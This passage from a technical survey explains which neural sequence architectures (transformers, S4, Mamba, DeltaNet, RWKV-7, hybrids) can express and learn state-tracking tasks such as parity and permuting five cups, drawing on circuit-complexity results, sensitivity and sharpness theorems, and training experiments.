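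The result can depend on what computation is allowed. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the TC0 bound doesn't apply to a model that writes intermediate text and reads it back. Chen and colleagues proved that one layer is enough for their composition task if the network can write down each intermediate value.

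## State-space models and linear recurrent networks

A recurrent network makes one update per symbol, so even a single layer performs 1,000 updates in a row on a list of 1,000 swaps. The argument that places transformers in TC0 relies on their fixed depth. It also applies to some recurrent networks, despite their sequential updates, because each update is so simple that a shallow circuit can compute the combined effect of all 1,000.

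In a linear recurrent network, the update is

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t.

The second term adds information about the current symbol, and the matrix A_t controls what happens to the information stored earlier. Suppose h contains five numbers, with a 1 at the ball's place and 0 everywhere else. If A_t can be a matrix that swaps two entries of h, one layer can follow the ball through a list of any length, but S4 and Mamba can't use such matrices.

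### Constant and diagonal matrices

If the hidden vector starts at zero, then after i symbols it is

h_i = Σ_{j≤i} (A_i A_{i−1} … A_{j+1}) B_j x_j.

In "The Illusion of State in State-Space Models", Merrill and colleagues turn this sum into a circuit. Each B_j x_j depends on a single position, and TC0 circuits can add the terms. Only the product of the A matrices might need more depth. If TC0 circuits can compute those products, the whole layer is in TC0, and so is any fixed number of layers.

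In S4, A is the same at every step, so each product is a power of one matrix, which TC0 circuits can compute. In Mamba, A_t is diagonal, so each product splits into separate products of ordinary numbers, which TC0 circuits can also compute. Mamba sets A_t = exp(δ_t A), where A is a fixed diagonal matrix and δ_t depends on the current symbol. Multiplying several of these gives

exp((δ_{j+1} + … + δ_i) A).

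How the layer carries earlier information forward depends only on the sum of the δ's, so the order of the later symbols doesn't affect it. With three or more cups, however, where the cups end up depends on the order of the swaps.

A log-precision network built from a fixed number of S4 or Mamba layers can therefore track five cups in sequences of every length only if TC0 equals NC1. An earlier paper by the designers of S4 claimed that linear state-space models can simulate recurrent networks in general, but its proof allowed an unlimited number of layers. The TC0 theorem covers the sum above, which equals the step-by-step update in exact arithmetic but can differ from it when a computer rounds. Merrill and colleagues assume that the difference is negligible.

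"The Illusion of State in State-Space Models" describes two ways to remove the limit on state tracking in these models. One is to apply a non-linear function at every update, which produces an ordinary recurrent network and rules out the usual parallel scan. The other, called input-dependent S4 (IDS4), is to let each input symbol select any transition matrix A_t. Each symbol of a finite automaton can then be written as a matrix of 0s and 1s, in which the column for each state has its 1 in the row for the next state. Multiplying these matrices composes the updates, so one layer is enough to track the automaton's state.

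### The experiment with 60-element groups

Merrill and colleagues tested these predictions on Z60, A4 × Z5 and A5, the three 60-state tasks described earlier. For each sequence length, they recorded the fewest layers a model needed to give the correct running product at every position in more than 90% of test sequences.

The ordinary recurrent network and IDS4 needed only one layer for all three groups at every length tested. For the two non-commutative groups (A4 × Z5 and A5), transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences got longer. The transformers needed at least as many layers as S4 or Mamba, and often more. Architectures with the same theoretical limit can therefore need different numbers of layers for the same sequence length.

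The results for A5 match the theory. The growth in depth for A4 × Z5 needs another explanation, because this group is solvable and its word problem is therefore in TC0. Merrill and colleagues suggest that these architectures either can't express a constant-depth solution or can't easily learn one. Later work supports the first explanation for Mamba. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, Sarrof and colleagues showed that diagonal networks with non-negative factors can solve only aperiodic tasks at every length, and A4 × Z5 is not aperiodic. For transformers, the second is more plausible, since idealised transformers of fixed depth can solve every solvable task.

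### Negative eigenvalues and reflections

A linear recurrent network can compute parity with a single number as its state. The state starts at 1, and the network multiplies it by −1 for each 1 in the input and leaves it unchanged for each 0. The bits 1011 give the states −1, −1, 1, −1, and the final −1 means that the count of 1s is odd. Mamba can't do this because it computes the multiplier as an exponential, which is never negative.

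An *eigenvalue* of a matrix is the factor by which it scales a vector that it otherwise leaves on the same line. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proved in 2025 that, assuming exact arithmetic, linear recurrent networks can't compute parity if all the eigenvalues of their matrices are non-negative. When a symbol repeats, the network multiplies its state by the same matrix each time. Parity requires the state to alternate, and repeated multiplication by non-negative factors can't produce a lasting alternation.

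DeltaNet, a linear network with a richer update than Mamba's, uses

A_t = I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, k_t is a vector of length 1 and β_t is a number, both computed from the current symbol. This matrix multiplies the part of the state along k_t by 1 − β_t and leaves everything perpendicular to k_t unchanged. With β_t = 1, it erases the part along k_t, and the network can write a new value there, much as `x = 4` overwrites a variable. In the original design, β_t lies between 0 and 1. Allowing values up to 2 lets the eigenvalue 1 − β_t go down to −1.

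This change makes swaps possible. Let k be the vector with 1/√2 in the first coordinate, −1/√2 in the second, and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the effect on a state that holds 3 and 7.

| β | First row of A | Second row of A | Result for (3, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | (5, 5) |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | (7, 3) |

For the second row, the component of the state along k is (3 − 7)/√2 = −4/√2. Multiplying it by 2k gives (−4, 4), and subtracting that from (3, 7) gives (7, 3). The matrix with β = 2 is a *Householder reflection*, which reverses the state's component along k and so swaps the two numbers. The other three entries don't change because k is zero there. With β = 1, the network replaces both numbers with their average, which erases the information about which cup had the ball.

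Reflections also preserve the length of a vector, so a long product of them can't make the state grow without limit or fade away. For a state with 96 rows, the network has to produce only 97 numbers per symbol to specify a reflection, compared with 9,216 for an arbitrary matrix.

### Richer updates

A single reflection can swap two cups but can't rotate three. Rotating three cups takes two successive swaps, and the second undoes the mirroring from the first, whereas a single reflection always produces a mirror image.

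*DeltaProduct* solves this by applying several reflections per symbol. Any permutation of k objects takes at most k − 1 swaps, so four reflections are enough for five cups. Adding layers to DeltaNet also works. In "Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?", Merrill and colleagues prove that four layers of DeltaNet can simulate any finite automaton. The first three layers break blocks of updates into matrices of the permitted form, and the fourth multiplies these together.

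*RWKV-7* forms its transition matrix by subtracting the product of a column vector and a row vector from a diagonal matrix. The two vectors can differ, so the transition matrix, unlike DeltaNet's, doesn't have to be symmetric. *PD-SSM* uses the transition matrix A_t = P_t D_t, where D_t is diagonal and each column of P_t has one 1 and zeros elsewhere. P_t can rearrange the entries of the state or merge several into one, so the model can represent both swaps and overwrites.

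Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, give up linearity instead. Their network stores a matrix H and updates it by

Z_t = tanh(H_{t−1} W + k_t v_tᵀ)
H_t = f_t H_{t−1} + (1 − f_t) Z_t,

where the vectors k_t and v_t and the forget gate f_t depend on the symbol. The matrix W is fixed, but tanh flattens out for large inputs, so a symbol can block some entries of the state and let others through. Mishra and colleagues prove that this network can do everything an ordinary recurrent network can, including simulating any finite automaton.

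| Network | What carries the state forward | Can it track five cups at every length? |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | One fixed matrix | Only if TC0 = NC1 |
| Mamba | A diagonal matrix with positive entries | Only if TC0 = NC1 |
| DeltaNet, β up to 2 | One reflection or partial reflection | Yes |
| DeltaProduct | Several reflections | Yes |
| RWKV-7 | A diagonal matrix minus a product of two vectors | Yes |
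| PD-SSM | A rearrangement or merger of scaled entries | Yes |
| M²RNN | A fixed matrix followed by tanh | Yes |

### Periodic behaviour from rounding

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* points out an exception to the rule that periodic tasks require negative eigenvalues. In the paper's experiments, recurrent networks with non-negative eigenvalues could unexpectedly learn StateBench's solvable tasks. These networks included Gated DeltaNet, which multiplies DeltaNet's matrix by an additional decay factor between 0 and 1.

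The paper proves that Gated DeltaNet with non-negative eigenvalues and fixed precision can solve every aperiodic task and some periodic ones, such as recognising strings that contain an even number of a's and no other symbols. The construction stores numbers as multiples of 1/25 and depends on rounding.

A small example shows how rounding can cause alternation. Measure everything in units of 1/25, and let k = (0.6, 0.8) and β = 1. The matrix then has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), and its eigenvalues are 0 and 1. Each symbol also writes the value 4 along k, which adds (2.4, 3.2). In exact arithmetic, a state that starts at (1, 3) moves to (1.6, 3.8) and stays there. Now round every product to the nearest whole unit:

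| State | First entry | Second entry | After adding (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0.64 − 1.44 → 1 − 1 = 0 | −0.48 + 1.08 → 0 + 1 = 1 | (2, 4) |
| (2, 4) | 1.28 − 1.92 → 1 − 2 = −1 | −0.96 + 1.44 → −1 + 1 = 0 | (1, 3) |

The state alternates for ever, so it records whether the number of symbols is even or odd.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* also proves that some periodic tasks don't require rounding. Different symbols can use different matrices, and a product of matrices with non-negative eigenvalues can have a negative one. For example, projecting the vector (1, 0) onto lines at 60, 120 and then 180 degrees halves its length each time, and the final vector points the opposite way. A repeated cycle of three symbols can therefore flip the vector's sign each cycle, although it also shrinks the vector by a factor of eight.

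The theorem doesn't cover all solvable tasks, although the paper's overview chart places this version of Gated DeltaNet at the solvable level. The theorem also doesn't show that trained networks use rounding in this way.

### Why linear updates stay parallel

Two linear updates in a row make another linear update. If the first turns h into A₁h + b₁ and the second turns h into A₂h + b₂, then together they turn h into

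A₂A₁h + (A₂b₁ + b₂).

Two successive linear updates combine into one, with a matrix and a vector of the same size as before, so a parallel scan can combine neighbouring blocks before the state entering them has been computed. Two updates that each include a tanh don't generally reduce to a single update of the same form. With only five possible states, one could tabulate the result for each, but a state vector of hundreds of numbers has far too many possible values.

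The numbers in these products can get longer in every round of the scan. In "Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?", Merrill and colleagues therefore place linear recurrent networks in a class called PNC1. Circuits in this class have logarithmic depth. They add, subtract and multiply whole numbers, then test whether the result is positive. Ordinary circuits can do the same work with slightly more depth. For inputs of 64,000 to 1 million tokens, Merrill and colleagues estimate the overhead at a factor of 3 compared with transformers.

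For non-linear networks with log precision, the best known circuits have depth proportional to (log n)², which makes them 16 to 20 times deeper at those lengths. Merrill and colleagues show that this extra depth is probably unavoidable, because such networks can solve problems for which nobody has found shallower circuits. One example is following a path through a graph. The input lists arrows between numbered points, at most one from each point, in order of their starting points. A non-linear network stores the number of its current point and updates it whenever the next arrow starts there. Under a standard type of conjecture, linear networks can't solve this problem at every size.

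Trained networks followed this pattern. All the architectures did well on graphs with up to 100 points, the range used in training. On graphs with up to 300 points, only the non-linear network stayed nearly perfect, while DeltaNet, RWKV-7, Mamba and the transformer lost much of their accuracy. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 did much better on a task that requires multiplying a sequence of 3 × 3 matrices, but Mamba and the transformer did poorly on it.

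### Learning from code traces

Siems and colleagues used their program traces to test whether networks can learn state tracking from next-token prediction. The traces are Python sessions in which occasional print statements reveal part of the state.

Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a pretrained transformer with 600 million parameters, was first fine-tuned on sessions with five variables and 64 commands. When each command was a single swap, accuracy fell as the gap between reveals grew from one command to four. When each command was an arbitrary permutation, the transformer didn't learn the task.

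Siems and colleagues then trained three networks with 280 million parameters from scratch on 15,000 sessions with arbitrary permutations. Each session had 8 to 64 commands, with a reveal every one, two, four or eight. In tests with 128 commands and a reveal every 16, DeltaNet with β up to 2 tracked the variables reliably in all five training runs, while the transformer and DeltaNet with β up to 1 failed. Since the two DeltaNets differ only in the range of β, the comparison is good evidence that the negative eigenvalue made the difference.

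The trained network also appears to use β values above 1. In layer 12, one attention-like head consistently set β close to 2. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers scaled that head's β values to between 0 and 1, but the same change to any other head in the layer had no effect.

### Where non-linear networks do better

Mishra and colleagues trained several recurrent networks on length-128 sequences of permutations of three objects and tested them on lengths up to 512. M²RNN and the GRU, both non-linear, stayed at least 99.5% accurate. Gated DeltaProduct with two reflections per symbol was almost perfect up to length 256 and then declined. Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2 didn't learn the task at all.

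This last result seems to conflict with DeltaNet's success on code, possibly because the tasks allow different numbers of reflections per permutation. In a typical word-problem test, each permutation is one symbol, so a DeltaNet layer can apply only one reflection for it. A permutation written as Python code takes several tokens, and the layer can apply a reflection at each one.

DeltaProduct may decline because training rarely makes β exactly 2. With β = 1.99, each swap multiplies the difference between two entries by −0.99. After 500 swaps of the same pair, less than 1% of the difference is left. In a non-linear network, tanh can push values back towards their limits after every step.

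Real programs also contain updates that a reader can't fully observe, such as `if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a`. After this line, a predictor needs a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible arrangement of the values. Siems and colleagues point out that updating the belief state isn't linear, because whenever a print statement rules out some arrangements, the predictor must divide the remaining probabilities by their sum. A linear network could postpone the division until the output, but the numbers in its state would then keep shrinking.

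In one example with three states, states 2 and 3 start with probability 1/2 each. At each step, half of the probability moves to state 1, and then a reveal rules out state 1. The correct probabilities for states 2 and 3 remain 1/2 after every reveal, but the values fall to 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on if they are not divided by their sum. In the 16-bit half-precision format, these undivided values round to zero after 24 reveals.

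A more compact method stores only the probability that each place contains each item. If a reveal shows which item is at a place, the network can write a 1 into that entry, which stops the entry from shrinking. The method still fails if a program repeatedly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap items 2 and 3, then reveals only that item 2 is back at place 2. A reader can infer where item 3 is, but the entry for item 3 in that place halves each time.

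Siems and colleagues conclude that linear networks with finite precision probably can't track such probabilities stably. Their argument covers two natural ways of storing the probabilities but doesn't rule out all others. The problem disappears if the text reveals the full state often enough.

### The cost in recall

Recurrent networks' advantage in state tracking comes with weaker recall. To repeat any list of m random bits after reading it once, a network must store m bits, by the same pigeonhole argument that gave the memory bound for Nerode classes. A fixed-size state cannot do this for every m, whereas a transformer keeps a record of every token and can look up any of them. Mishra and colleagues found that older non-linear networks, which store a vector instead of a matrix, scored about 20 points below Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet on retrieval tasks.

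Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention layers. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that alternates three layers of Gated DeltaNet with one layer of attention. The model allows negative eigenvalues, unlike the hybrids Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear. Each Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 MiB regardless of text length, whereas a standard attention layer in the same configuration needs 512 MiB for 32,000 tokens.

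The paper defines a task called *state-based recall* that requires both state tracking and recall. The input gives a long row of bits and assigns each of five variables a position in the row. It then swaps the variables' positions many times, and the model must output the bit at the position that `a` now holds. A recurrent network can't store an arbitrarily long row. If TC0 differs from NC1, no fixed-depth transformer can track the swaps at every length. A hybrid can track the positions with Gated DeltaNet and then look up the bit with attention, or look up all five bits first and then track the swaps. In experiments, small hybrids stayed accurate as the inputs grew, while networks with only one kind of layer got worse.

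Idealised hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet can solve every problem in NC1 if they have enough padding tokens. Attention uses Barrington's construction to translate the problem into a sequence of permutations of five objects, and Gated DeltaNet composes the permutations.

Olmo Hybrid also did better than Olmo 3, a transformer of about the same size, in ordinary language modelling. It reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. After the second phase of training, it scored higher in every main evaluation category but slightly lower on two of the additional tests. On RULER, a test of long inputs, it scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3. Much of that gap came from a different method of adapting the model to long inputs, since Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 with Olmo 3's method.

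These gains don't show that better state tracking improves language modelling. The two models differ in the whole design of three quarters of their layers, and the layers that Gated DeltaNet replaced could attend only to a limited window of recent tokens. Merrill and colleagues say it isn't obvious why the ability to solve particular formal problems should improve results on unrelated tests, and offer a theoretical explanation.

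Hybrids can also include non-linear recurrent layers, but these slow training because they process a sequence one step at a time. Mishra and colleagues found that a hybrid with a single M²RNN layer gained about as much accuracy as one that used M²RNN for all its recurrent layers, and its training speed stayed within 6% of the Gated DeltaNet hybrid's.

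## Parity, and why a network may fail to learn what it can express

A linear recurrent network can compute parity with one number that changes sign at every 1 in the input. Transformers can compute parity too, at least in exact arithmetic, but training rarely produces a solution that works on long inputs. Parity is therefore the standard example of a task that a network can express but has difficulty learning.

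### Hahn's limits

In 2020, Michael Hahn proved two limits on transformers. The first is that hard attention can't compute parity at every length. The second is that, with softmax attention and no layer normalisation, changing one bit of an n-bit input changes the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by n, as *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) restates it. This is because attention takes an average, and if the scores have fixed upper and lower limits, no position can get more than a small multiple of 1/n of the total weight.

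Flipping one bit always reverses the parity, so the limit forces the network's outputs for odd and even inputs closer together as n grows. The outputs can still fall on the correct sides of zero, so the limit rules out a fixed margin between the two answers but not correct answers. It applies equally to reporting the first bit of the input, which transformers learn easily, so it can't explain why parity is harder to learn.

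### Parity in two layers

David Chiang and Peter Cholak showed in 2022 that two layers of softmax attention can compute parity. Their network counts the 1s and uses the count, k, as an address. The input has n positions, including a special token at position 0, and the encoding of each position i includes the numbers i/n and (−1)ⁱ.

1. In the first layer, one head attends equally to all positions and computes the average k/n.
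2. The small network at position i then computes [max(0, k − i + 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i − 1)]/n. This is 1/n when i = k and 0 everywhere else, so it marks position k.
3. In the second layer, one head puts more weight on even positions and another on odd positions. Subtracting the second result from the first gives a positive number if the mark is at an even position and a negative number if it is at an odd one.

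For the bits 1011, n is 5 and k is 3. The average is 3/5, so the network marks position 3, and the output is negative because 3 is odd.

The mark has size 1/n and each head averages over n positions, so the output shrinks in proportion to 1/n². With 1,000 positions, it is at most about two millionths. Layer normalisation can restore its size by dividing the vector by the standard deviation of its entries. In practice, networks add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which limits the amplification. Layer normalisation can restore the full margin at every length only if ε is zero.

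Chiang and Cholak couldn't find such a solution by training. In their hand-built network, small changes to one parameter greatly increased the loss.

### Fewer assumptions and the minimum depth

Chiang and Cholak's encoding i/n depends on the input length, which isn't available in advance when a model processes the input from left to right. A three-layer construction from 2025 avoids this, but it requires every position to be able to attend to all the others. A two-layer construction from the same year uses hard attention and sets ε to zero.

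*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) removes all these assumptions but uses four layers. Its network uses softmax attention, has no layer normalisation, and works whether or not positions can attend to later ones. It also uses the count to select a position, but it puts almost all its attention on position k and reads off whether that position is even or odd. This works when 1s make up a small enough fraction of the input, so the network first splits the input into a fixed number of sparser lists and combines their parities at the end.

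Hahn's limit doesn't apply to the network because its position encodings, and therefore its attention scores, grow with input length. One encoding is i¹⁰ at position i, which is 10³⁰ at position 1,000. Kozachinskiy and colleagues argue that polynomial growth makes the construction usable at practical lengths, but they didn't train any networks, and values this large are far above those that trained networks normally use.

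They also proved that one layer is never enough, even with unlimited precision. The proof uses a quantity that also helps explain why training fails.

### Average sensitivity

The *sensitivity* of a yes-or-no function at an input is the number of bits that would change the answer if each were flipped on its own. The function's *average sensitivity* is the mean over all 2ⁿ inputs of length n. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity has average sensitivity n, the highest possible value.

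The majority function outputs 1 if its input has more 1s than 0s, and 0 otherwise. With 101 bits, a single flip can change the output only if the input has 50 or 51 ones, which is true of 15.8% of inputs. In each of these, flipping any one of 51 bits changes the output, so the average sensitivity is 0.158 × 51 ≈ 8. As n grows, the fraction of nearly balanced inputs falls in proportion to 1/√n, while the number of bits in them that can change the output grows in proportion to n. The average sensitivity therefore grows in proportion to √n.

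| Function of 101 bits | Average sensitivity | Inputs on which no single flip matters |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 101 | None |
| Majority | 8.0 | 84% |
| First bit | 1 | None |

In a one-layer transformer, each attention head outputs ratios of weighted sums of the bits. The rest of the network performs a fixed number of operations on these ratios, so the answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials whose degree doesn't grow with n. By a theorem of Daniel Kane, the average sensitivity of such a function is at most √n times a power of log n. Majority, which one layer can compute, has average sensitivity within this bound, but parity exceeds it.

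Tracking five cups is as sensitive as parity, in the sense that replacing any single swap with a different one changes the final arrangement.

### Why solutions for sensitive functions are brittle

Hahn and Rofin asked what the weights of a transformer must look like if it computes a sensitive function. Attention dilutes the effect of each bit, so some other part of the network has to amplify it. They proved that

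C × (average of B²) ≥ s/√(n log n) − H/n,

where B measures how much layer normalisation amplifies differences, C grows with the size of the weights, s is the average sensitivity and H is the number of heads. For parity, the right side grows almost as fast as √n, so longer inputs require larger weights or more amplification. For majority and the first bit, it doesn't grow.

Layer normalisation amplifies strongly only when the entries of a vector are almost equal, so that their standard deviation is close to zero. A small random change to the weights usually makes the entries less equal. This reduces the amplification, and single bits lose their influence. If a network computes parity on long inputs, most networks with similar weights therefore compute much less sensitive functions.

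To state this precisely, Hahn and Rofin define *sharpness* as the average of

(T_{θ+Δ}(x) − T_θ(x))²,

where T_θ(x) is the output on input x of a network with weights θ. The average is over random inputs of length n and random changes Δ of a fixed size. Suppose the answers are −1 and 1 and the vectors have more than 12 times as many entries as the network has layers. For very small Δ and very long inputs, the sharpness is then at least about s/n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the width of the network. For parity, s/n is 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs 0. For majority, s/n approaches zero, so the theorem places no limit on how flat the solution can be.

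At a fixed input length, a small enough change to the weights may do no harm, but any fixed change does harm once the input is long enough. Training only approximates the exact solution, so a transformer that has almost learned a correct method for parity will still fail on long enough inputs.

### Measuring sharpness

Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on parity, majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, with a separate network for each length from 4 to 30. They then measured sharpness by adding random noise to the weights. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For the other three functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. They discarded the runs that hadn't learned the function, so the results don't show how often training succeeds.

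They also averaged 39 successful runs on the parity of 25 bits. Sharpness rose dramatically just when the loss dropped to zero, as one would expect if the networks had fallen into a narrow valley.

In another experiment, networks trained on part of a random function of ten bits filled in the rest of its 1,024 answers. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, and networks trained on the full completed functions had lower sharpness than networks trained on the full originals.

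The theorem describes the weights around a solution, not the path that training takes, so it doesn't rule out learning parity through training. It covers only encoders and leaves open whether the same limits hold for models in which each position can use only earlier positions.

### What random weights can compute

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, extended this work by looking at how sensitivity is distributed over inputs rather than only its average. They considered a transformer with L layers and vectors of D numbers, with weights drawn at random from a bounded region. With probability 1, such a network has at least

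n^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs on which no single flip matters, once n is large enough. Parity has no such inputs. The weights that compute parity at every length with a fixed margin therefore have zero volume, like a line in a plane.

The abstract calls functions without such inputs "provably unlearnable", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. Training changes the weights systematically, and the paper's argument that training inherits the bias of random weights relies on an analogy with Bayesian inference and on results about other learning procedures.

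The theorem also applies to the first bit, which has no such inputs either. Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learned the first bit reliably at moderate lengths, and they suggest that the theorem may take effect only at lengths longer than those used in practice. For a network with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the formula gives about n⁵⁹ inputs. There are only 2ⁿ inputs in total, so the bound can't hold until n is above about 530. The theorem therefore can't explain why parity is hard for transformers to learn at 20 or 40 bits. Average sensitivity better fits the difference in difficulty between the two tasks, because it is n for parity and 1 for the first bit.

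### Length generalization and C-RASP

C-RASP, the small programming language used earlier for brackets, gives another way to predict which solutions will work on longer inputs. A C-RASP program can test which symbol is at each position, count how many positions so far pass a test, add and subtract these counts, and compare the result with a constant. To compute majority, it subtracts the number of 0s from the number of 1s and checks whether the result is positive.

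Researchers think that transformers tend to generalize to inputs longer than those they were trained on when the task has a C-RASP program. Xinting Huang and colleagues gave a theoretical argument for this in 2024, assuming an idealized learner that prefers simple solutions. Consistent with this, trained transformers stay accurate beyond their training lengths on majority and Dyck-1 but fail on parity.

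No C-RASP program computes parity. On an input of all 1s, every test of a symbol gives the same result at every position, so each count either stays at zero or equals the number of positions so far. Comparing a sum of such counts with a constant gives a result that changes at most once as the input gets longer. Any tests based on these results also eventually stop changing, but parity alternates forever. The same argument applies to every task in which the state cycles when an update is repeated, including the five cups.

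C-RASP also cannot express some aperiodic tasks, such as recalling the last value written to a variable when any number of irrelevant symbols can follow it. A task outside C-RASP may still be learnable up to the lengths in the training data, so the amount of data this requires also matters.

### How much data state tracking needs

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) derives an upper bound on the error of an idealised transformer that fits its training data with small weights and low sharpness. For parity, the bound grows exponentially with input length if the network answers in a single pass, but only linearly if it writes out the running parity. An upper bound can't show that a single pass needs that much more data, though.

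Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured the requirement directly in more than 200,000 training runs. Their main task was adding numbers modulo m, with m from 2 to 100, and parity is the case m = 2. The maximum length was 5, 10, 20 or 30. They compared three kinds of training signal:

- only the final total
- the running total as a label at each input symbol
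- the running totals written out after the input, as a chain of thought

For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set, up to 16 million examples, with which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. The transformer had six layers, and the LSTM and a linear recurrent network with unrestricted transition matrices had one each. The table shows the results for parity with mixed lengths.

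| Network and training signal | Up to 5 bits | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, final total | 37 | 549 | Not learned | Not learned |
| Transformer, label at each symbol | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| LSTM, final total | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| Linear recurrent network, final total | 6 | 27 | 38 | 70 |
| LSTM, label at each symbol | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The LSTM could learn from two examples because a recurrent network only has to learn what each of two symbols does to each of two states, and a single long labeled example contains all four cases.

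The difference between the transformer and the LSTM grew with the number of states. On sequences of up to 20 symbols, with a label at each symbol, the transformer needed 66,800 examples to learn addition modulo 3 and 2 million for modulo 5, and it didn't learn addition modulo 10. The LSTM needed 6, 80 and 247 examples for the same three tasks.

Recurrent networks weren't better in every format. When the running totals came after the input, the transformer needed 1,700 examples for addition modulo 5 with up to 20 symbols, and the LSTM needed 68,100. This format requires the network to recall the whole input, which recurrent networks do less well than transformers.

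### Whether different lengths share a solution

Ebrahimi and colleagues then tested whether learning one length helps with another. Their *sharing factor* is

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint,

where N_n is the number of examples needed to learn length n alone and N_joint is the number needed to learn all lengths up to L with one network. If κ is well above 1, examples of one length help the network learn the others. If it is about 1, training one network on all lengths saves nothing over training a separate network for each.

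On addition modulo 5, the transformer's sharing factor was about 1 or lower with every training signal. With chain of thought it was 0.28, so learning all lengths together took more than three times as many examples as learning each one separately. With the other two signals, Mamba did slightly better than the transformer. The LSTM and the linear recurrent network had factors well above 1, except with chain of thought. Permutations of five objects showed the same pattern.

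Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to an "induction bias", by analogy with the inductive step in a mathematical proof. What a recurrent network learns about its update applies at every sequence length, whereas a transformer can compute the state from scratch at each position.

The networks with high sharing factors were also the ones that worked on inputs twice as long as those in training. The transformer did no better than chance on these inputs in any setting. However, it was based on GPT-2, which learns a separate vector for each position, so the longer inputs contained positions it had never seen. The sharing factor doesn't have this problem because it uses only lengths from the training range. But it measures how much data the networks need, so it is only indirect evidence that a transformer uses different internal mechanisms for different lengths.

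### Telling an unlearned task from an inexpressible one

A network may fail a task because it has too little training data, because training does not find a solution, or because no setting of its weights solves the task. Accuracy on the training data is the first thing to check. If it is high but accuracy on new inputs of the same lengths is low, the network has memorised examples and may need more of them. If both are low, more examples alone are unlikely to help. Changing one part of the experiment at a time can then narrow down the cause.

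| Change | What success after the change suggests |
|---|---|
| Label the state at every symbol | The network could already express a solution, but the final answer was too weak a signal |
| Add training data of the same lengths | The network lacked examples |
| Train on the lengths where it failed | It can express a solution there, but hadn't learned one that extends to them |
| Add layers | The network was too shallow, or deeper networks are easier to train |

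The last result is ambiguous. If the longest input the network can handle grows steadily with depth, as it did for transformers trained on A5, depth is probably the limit. One set of hand-built weights that works is enough to prove that the shallower network can express the task at that length.

Failed training runs, however many, don't prove that a network can't express a task. Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformer didn't learn the parity of 20 bits from final answers, even when every input had the same length, but Hahn and Rofin's networks learned the parity of 25 bits from final answers with a different design and training procedure. Showing that a task is inexpressible requires a proof, such as the one that rules out parity in a single layer.

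On parity with up to 20 bits, the six-layer transformer failed when trained only on final answers but succeeded when trained on 2,000 examples with a label at each symbol. In both cases it had the same architecture and had to compute the answer in a single pass, so it could express a solution but failed to learn one from final answers alone. Success with a written chain of thought would not have shown this, because the network would no longer have been computing the answer in a single pass.

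## Adding serial steps with written reasoning or repeated layers

A language model that writes before answering runs all its layers once for every token it produces, and each run can use the tokens from earlier runs. If the model writes down the state after every swap, the next run can start from that state instead of the beginning of the list. The chain of dependent operations then grows with the length of the text, although the number of layers stays the same.

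Call the cups A to E, in order from place 1 to place 5, with the ball under B. For the five swaps from the start of this report, the model could write one arrangement per swap:

| Swap | Written arrangement | Place of B and the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ABCDE | 2 |
| 1–3 | CBADE | 2 |
| 2–5 | CEADB | 5 |
| 3–4 | CEDAB | 5 |
| 5–1 | BEDAC | 1 |
| 4–2 | BADEC | 1 |

To write each line, the model needs only the line above it and the next swap, so the transformer works like a recurrent network whose hidden state is the last line of text. If each arrangement is a single token, 1,000 swaps take about 1,000 passes, which must run one after another.

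### How many steps are enough

Applying a swap to a written arrangement is easy, but the model also has to find the right swap in the list. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, solve this by counting. When their network has written t states, including the starting one, it computes 1/t by attending evenly to a start symbol and the text written since the input ended. It computes 1/j for the j-th input symbol in the same way. Layer normalisation then turns each number x into a vector of length 1 in the direction (x, 1, −x, −1). The dot product of two such vectors is 1 only if their numbers are equal, so symbol t gets the highest attention score.

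With this method, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton on an input of n symbols by writing n + 1 tokens. The proof assumes averaging hard attention, log precision and slightly more flexible layer normalisation than usual.

Writing only about log n steps for an input of n tokens doesn't help much. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, show why with a counting argument. If the model writes log₂ n tokens and each is a 0 or a 1, there are only n possible texts. A constant-depth circuit can check all of them in parallel, testing whether each token is the one the model would write after the preceding tokens. Exactly one text passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. For an input of 1,000 tokens, this means checking 1,024 texts of ten tokens each.

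| Steps for n symbols | What a transformer can solve | Five cups at every length? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Only if TC0 = NC1 |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in TC0 | Only if TC0 = NC1 |
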